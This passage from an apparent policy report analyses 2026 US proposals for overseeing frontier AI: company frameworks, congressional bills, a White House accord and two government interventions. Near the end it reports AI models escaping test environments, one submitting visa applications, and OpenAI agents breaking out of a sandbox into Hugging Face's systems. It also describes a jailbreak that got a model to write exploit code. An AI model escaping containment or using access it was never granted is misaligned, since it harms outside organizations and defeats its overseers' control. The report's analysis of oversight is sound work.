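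Developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results when they released a significantly more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Each would also have to engage an outside evaluator, which could use the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted reports and question its staff. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's assessment. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

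Anthropic offers several options for enforcement. In the most detailed one, an agency could act if it found any of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

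The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The first three grounds are useful because officials could establish them without determining how dangerous a model was. For example, if a developer had given its evaluator only two days with a model, the agency could delay the developer's next release for that reason alone.

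To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests lawmakers could bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. An outside firm's opinion would then largely determine whether the government could intervene. If the government's weapons specialists thought a model was dangerous but the developer and its evaluator disagreed, the agency would have to find fault with the evaluation before it could act. Lawmakers could also require the agency to seek every remedy from a court, which could issue temporary orders when danger was imminent.

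The framework resembles aviation regulation less than Amodei's comparison suggests. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA approves its design, but under Anthropic's framework a developer could publish its documents and release the model unless the agency intervened. In the hypothetical case of the biological test three weeks before a release, the agency might also lack grounds to act, because the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed" and only the developer's own staff are using this model.

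### OpenAI: a compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would let the developer decide whether to release them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) annotates the blueprint and points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed a deadline.

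The deadline would matter most when developers released models close together. Suppose five developers each release a major model every three months, and each test takes 30 days. CAISI would run 20 tests a year and, on average, have fewer than two under way at a time. But if all five developers released models in the same month, an office staffed for two tests would miss three deadlines, and those models could go on sale without a finished evaluation.

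OpenAI's blueprint would also require annual outside audits to check whether developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Each developer would decide what to withhold from its public reports. Developers would be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that followed the rules. Khan thinks liability is what would give the other duties consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle. Liability also comes after the harm, too late in the case of a pathogen.

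More broadly, Khan objects that the blueprint relies on measurements and definitions that do not exist. It never defines "severe risk", although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI wants CAISI to create these methods with the companies it will measure. Definitions can take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident.

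### The House bills: money first, then power

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, for three years. CAISI could pay specialists up to the vice president's salary, which is less than $300,000. It would license verifiers and could order extra audits. The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million a day and court orders making developers comply. But the draft has no section on suspending a model because it is dangerous. Instead, CAISI's director would report to Congress by January 2028 on any powers the office lacked.

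The draft would also bar governments from regulating an activity using information that a developer gave CAISI under CAISI's general duties. Taken literally, this means that a developer could show CAISI the worrying biological result and no regulator could act on it. A similar promise encouraged pilots to report their mistakes to NASA. But NASA had no power over pilots, whereas CAISI would also run the compulsory audits, and the draft does not clearly separate information from those audits from information given under the general duties.

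In July, the FRONTIER Act turned one part of the draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It adds the power to stop a model but authorizes no budget or special pay. In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Commerce decides provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
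2. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It can restrict development and internal use as well as release.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary has made a full written finding and issued a final order. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.
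5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C., but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

A company that violates an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully would face up to 10 years in prison. The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use other laws for other purposes.

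These are strong powers, but the FRONTIER Act's time limits discourage their use. The Secretary must justify an order again after 90 days but never has to justify doing nothing. By contrast, a bank supervisor who decides not to close a critically undercapitalized bank must justify that decision again after 90 days.

The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The Secretary therefore could not use an emergency order against a dangerous model trained with fewer.

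In the biological case, officials could learn of the problem two weeks before the release but have no clear legal grounds to delay it. If a verifier concludes that a model's new abilities have invalidated its earlier approval, it must report this within seven days, even if the danger is not imminent. The developer then has 21 days to send the government its response.

| Question | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | June House draft | FRONTIER Act |
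|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the trigger? | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A planned release | A safety incident or a verifier's adverse finding | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who must report, and to whom? | The developer reports incidents to the agency within 15 days; the evaluator publishes its review | The developer submits the model to CAISI | The developer reports incidents to CAISI within 15 days; the verifier sends CAISI its findings | The developer reports incidents, and the verifier reports imminent risks, to Commerce within 72 hours |
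| Who decides? | The agency, or a court if the agency has to sue | The developer | The developer, unless a court orders it to comply with the law | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What may they order? | Fines, a ban on further releases, or limits on models in use | CAISI cannot stop a release | Extra audits, fines and compliance with the law | Suspension or restriction of the model |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model after the deadline | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model, and any existing order lapses |

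The most important row is the last, which shows that in all four plans the developer can release the model if officials are slow, unsure or unwilling to act. Thomas's SRO would have a more cautious default, because a model would have to pass the SRO's tests before release.

### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill could still pass through the regular process, and Warner promised to keep pushing it. But the Senate was about to go into recess until after the November elections, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it has not passed when this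 Congress ends in January 2027.

An earlier bill from Warner, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). In the biological case, the agency would have received the model at about the time the result came in and would have had three weeks for its own tests. A developer that failed to comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

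This bill also avoids the FRONTIER Act's problem with computation. The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). That definition would cover a dangerous model even if it took little computation to build, but developers would have to test a model to know whether the law applied.

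*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was negotiating a rival bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override US states' AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On the day Cruz stopped Warner's bill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks had stalled.

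Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on another AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed six principles for legislation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

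### What would happen to US states' laws

Many of these plans involve preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. President Trump has urged Congress to preempt states' AI rules, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of laws in California, New York and Illinois and then stop states from regulating the same risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. If Congress copied those laws and preempted the rest, it would turn the states' compromises into a national ceiling.

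Khan warns that preemption could also leave a gap, because Congress can block state laws immediately but will need years to replace them. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk, and nothing in the bill delays that ban.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the federal incident-reporting system might not open until the end of June, and large developers would not need a safety framework or an audit until January 2028. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one with room for clients, but the bill sets no deadline for that licence. If it came at the end of 2027, verifiers might not start work until the end of 2028.

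The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It was less clear which state laws it would cover, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would not override several recent state measures.

Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own framework. Even then, it would limit preemption to specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and would let people continue to sue under state law. Requiring a federal law that strong would prevent the gap Khan describes only if the federal system had to be working, not just enacted, before state laws were preempted.

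### An agency or an SRO?

Supporters of an agency argue first that it would be more accountable than a self-regulatory organization (SRO). If a Secretary of Commerce allows the release of a dangerous model, Congress can demand an explanation and voters can blame the president, whereas an SRO's governors would answer mainly to one another and to a supervising agency. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026).

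An agency also avoids two problems that SROs face. Courts are still deciding how much enforcement power a private body may have, but nobody doubts that Congress can give such power to a public official. An agency also has its own findings, so it does not depend on a private body to pass them on. INPO's warnings about Peach Bottom did not reach the state.

Supporters of an SRO have the better argument on pay. The June draft caps pay at less than a third of the roughly $1 million a year that Thomas would pay engineers. The agency would need fewer engineers if it used outside evaluators, but it would still need people who could tell when an evaluation was wrong, as the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS showed.

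Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of licensed private firms. But Khan adds that using the government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise in tests would require clearances and interagency arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form.

An agency must usually publish a binding rule for comment and explain it before the rule takes effect. An SRO's rules would need an agency's approval, which can also take months, so its speed advantage is limited. When a release is three weeks away, the power to issue an immediate order matters more than the speed of rulemaking, and the FRONTIER Act gives that power to an official.

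The most serious objection to an agency is that it would be open to political pressure. A president could have the Secretary of Commerce block a critic's model or ignore a dangerous one from a friendly company. Anthropic would require the agency to treat models of equal ability alike, and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons for final orders, and notice to Congress within three days of any order. These safeguards would help a company that the government had treated unfairly, but they would do little for the public if the government chose not to act, because there would be no order to challenge. Regulators waited too long to act at Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX.

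An SRO could test a model and publish a warning even if the president didn't want it to. That is an advantage, although the president would control the agency overseeing the SRO. Congress could get much of the same benefit by giving outside evaluators a right to publish their findings, as Anthropic proposes.

### Where the companies disagree

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the positions of five developers. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test models and block their release. OpenAI would make CAISI the main testing body, but its policy agenda does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Khan, working from the more detailed June blueprint, concludes that CAISI could not. By September, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel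 US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Google has proposed an industry-funded body but prefers self-certification. Microsoft's stated position is the strictest, since a regulator would license both powerful models and the data centres used to train them. But Microsoft published that plan in 2023, before such rules seemed likely to affect its next release.

Meta rejects reviews before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead through a delay of "even" a month. It would instead give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training. Officials could learn about a dangerous ability months earlier than under OpenAI's or Anthropic's plan, but they would have no new power to act on it.

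## The White House accord and the labs' planned standards authority

While these bills waited in Congress, six leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, promising to control and audit their own models. Three of them were also planning a private standards body.

### Orders that let the government look

In early May 2026 the White House was considering an order to create a working group that could oversee tests of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said the White House was recognizing that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The institute thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model was a wake-up call. But the order planned for that month fell through after the last-minute calls that Frazier and Rozenshtein describe.

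On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary 30-day review in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of hacking before their release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The agencies cannot approve or block a launch. The order also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches, according to the accounting firm EY. Patches are a sensible response to a model that finds software flaws, but nothing comparable exists for a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A model dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology could also fall outside the review.

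On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to settle a voluntary framework for government access to models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). The White House did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocates told Trump that the framework "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell what officials were supposed to do after a bad test result.

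Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had favored going further, with a standards body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information summarized in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page document, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign. A source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI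 industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before.

The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. It originally set no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration agreed on some.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
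| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

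The wording on computer systems is a response to recent incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures.

The four layers resemble the way US listed companies check their accounts. Managers keep the books, internal auditors check the managers' controls, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But financial auditors work to common standards, and they must sometimes report to the government, a duty the accord doesn't give AI auditors. Under a 1995 law, if an auditor formally tells a company's board that managers have not dealt with a serious illegal act, the board has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send its report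 to the SEC by the end of the next business day.

The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it set its threshold for biological danger too high, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls worked even though they had let a dangerous model through. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a verifier would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were good enough.

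The board committee may also find it hard to be independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could vote out directors who displeased him by delaying a model.

No one is responsible for enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sometimes treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. A company that plainly ignored the accord might therefore still face legal action.

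### The December deadlines

The deadlines came from a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The companies also have until the end of December to draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

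These dates let outsiders check whether a company has acted at all. By January, they should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place. The board committees could hold their first meetings before any auditor has reported.

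The wording is also open to dispute. The White House's December statement, quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. It also says the auditor will "monitor model safety", which sounds broader than checking whether controls work as intended. An auditor could cite this statement to justify questioning a company's thresholds, and the company could cite the September text to object.

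### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He headed the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020.

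The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as reported in Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

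An incident at Anthropic had already prompted the task force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning gives companies a reason to report problems promptly, because the officials behind it run agencies that buy from them and can make business harder for them. But it creates no legal duty, and a company would have to guess how long it could wait before reporting a problem.

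Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about problems. Stan lists breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and unspecified "other issues" among the problems it should cover. The named examples are all failures in use or in a company's security. A worrying result in a laboratory test might count as one of the other issues, but a developer that didn't want to report it could argue that nothing had happened yet.

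### The planned standards authority

Five days before the accord, The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own safety body, without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

The companies modeled the planned authority on FINRA. According to Stan, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined.

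A developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models and would lose only some reputation, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can hardly stay in business. Membership would matter more if insurers or large customers required it. Nuclear utilities, for example, are encouraged to belong to INPO because insurers rely on its practices. Federal purchasing rules like those Thomas suggests would also help. Without such pressure, the members most likely to leave would be those that a strict rule was about to stop.

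Antitrust law is another difficulty. The authority could probably publish a testing method without much legal risk, but a rule requiring members to hold back their models for a month might need an exemption.

Who ran the tests would also matter. The authority could write standards and leave the testing to CAISI, which would be useful because private experts could update the tests quickly and public officials would see the results. If private firms ran all the tests, they would lack the government's secret information about weapons, and the government might not learn what they found.

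Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. The planned authority could help by certifying auditors, but the companies are due to hire theirs by 31 December, possibly before the authority exists. A company could choose an auditor and then help write the certification rules. Even with good rules, the audited companies would control the body that approves the auditors they pay.

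### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has an organization for some of this work. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes advice on safety practices and funds research. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to misuse or attack them, and dangerous new capabilities. The last category could include a worrying biological result. But the agreement does not require companies to delay a release.

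Thomas would have built a self-regulatory organization (SRO) on the Forum, but the three companies planning the authority apparently preferred a new body. This would let them choose new leaders and rules, but they would have to hire staff, set up an information-sharing system and recruit members, all of which the Forum already has.

The Forum may nevertheless be gaining a public role. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, on the technology news site Paktechstan, that the task force will now communicate with the accord's signatories through the Forum. A shared channel could help officials notice that two companies had found the same problem, but it could also let an industry group play down bad news before it reached the government. xAI signed the accord but was not a Forum member when Thomas described the group in April, so the channel might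 exclude one of the developers that officials most need to hear from.

### The case for starting with promises

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing it. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in January, large developers would not need an outside audit for another year. Three or four generations of models could appear in the meantime.

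A voluntary system can also give lawmakers something to build on. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations, and Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but one that leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Auditors who have spent a year inside these companies would know which records they need and which tests are easy to game. Congress could then use what they learned to write requirements into law with less guesswork.

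The power grid offers some support for this. NERC had decades of experience with voluntary standards before Congress made them compulsory, and the first binding standards took effect within two years of the law. But Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout. Waiting for a comparable disaster would be far too dangerous with a technology that could help cause an epidemic.

INPO is a more encouraging precedent because the nuclear industry created it without waiting for a law. But unlike the accord's auditors, INPO worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant.

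### The case against

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing AI's risks requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions, Duball reports. The accord does little about that race, because a signatory that delays a release still risks losing customers to the other five signatories or to companies that did not sign, such as Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers.

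The promised internal oversight also depends on managers listening. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face hack. Managers could also ignore an internal team under the accord, although that team would at least have a board committee to report to.

Another danger is that the accord could take the place of a law. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and if companies meet the January deadlines, he could cite that as a reason none is needed. Those deadlines mostly concern appointments and paperwork, which a company can complete without making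 any model safer. Better evidence that the accord works would be an audit that found a company's controls inadequate, followed by a delayed release.

Supporters can fairly reply that Congress was deadlocked, so the realistic alternative in September was probably no agreement at all. That justifies signing the accord, but not using it as a reason to stop work on a law. To prevent that, Congress could set a date on which the four layers become compulsory unless it has passed something stronger.

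### The biological test under the accord

Suppose all four layers are in place when the developer gets its worrying result, three weeks before release. The first layer has worked, since the company was monitoring the model's biological abilities and found a problem.

The internal team must now make sure the company fixes the problem. New safeguards are ready, so managers can say the company has already fixed it. The team might object that nobody has spent long trying to break the safeguards, but the accord doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

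The external auditor may not be at work that month. If it is, it will ask whether the company's monitoring operated as intended, and the answer will be yes, because the monitoring caught the result. A determined auditor could also question the safeguards and report its doubts to the board committee, but the accord does not require it to tell the government.

As the last step, the board committee's directors could press the chief executive to postpone the release, and might well do so if the auditor's report was alarming. But they would have to meet within three weeks, understand a disputed experiment and overrule managers who know far more about it. INPO's president also took his concerns about Peach Bottom to a committee of the utility's board, but only after the NRC had shut the plant.

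The planned standards authority could count such results as reportable incidents. Its members would then learn that one of them had a problem, and the competitor might check its own model more carefully. Both companies could still release on schedule unless the authority could also order a delay.

The finding could reach the state if the developer chose to send it to the task force or CAISI. Officials could then test the model, call the chief executive and ask for a delay, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might agree. If it refused, the accord would give officials no power to require the delay.

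## When the US government stepped in during 2026, and when it did not

In June 2026, more than three months before the accord, the US government used export law to force a frontier model off the market. It did so without any of the powers that the bills in Congress would create. In July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, officials left the response largely to OpenAI.

### The Fable 5 order

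On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

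At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model, even someone inside the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

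The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks said that it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

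Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all could write the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. Officials could still have worried that anyone who found one gap in the safeguards might find a wider one. Anthropic had said at the launch that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to such techniques.

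Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It can issue one without public comment or the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application can involve. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

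The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Sending a question to a model and reading the answer also may not be an export. Under the rules, a company exports technology to a foreigner inside the United States when it "releases" the technology to that person. A Fable 5 user never receives the model's weights or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

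Commerce would probably reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. That argument would support a ban on those answers more easily than a ban on the whole model.

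The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks.

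Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the letter, Kessler said that CAISI is where Commerce assesses models. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the government needed another reason for such a drastic order, and the letter did not include one.

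### A request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

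CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source said the administration had given the company a green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing of model releases. But Commerce had imposed a license requirement on Anthropic ten days after Trump signed that order.

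OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but Commerce had just shut down a competitor's best models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. The request had two practical advantages over the Fable 5 order: officials made it before the model's public release, and trusted partners kept their access during the tests. But OpenAI had no published test to pass and no formal decision to appeal.

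### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. It announced the breach on 16 July and had already reported it to the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and notified Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

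OpenAI acted fairly quickly once it understood what had happened, but by then nine days had passed since its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. One of its teams had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the wider problem. A duty to tell the government within 72 hours of discovering an incident would not have helped during those nine days. Such a duty might have helped in May if it had covered unauthorized internet access and the team had recognized what it was seeing.

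No federal law specifically required OpenAI to report what its agents had done. State laws arguably didn't either, because most of their reporting categories apply only after serious harm has occurred (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

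Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, was briefed on the incident and monitored it, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Two House members, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down a model that took dangerous actions its developer had not intended. OpenAI decided for itself to lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible and delay the training of its most advanced models. It also let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior and publish their own report.

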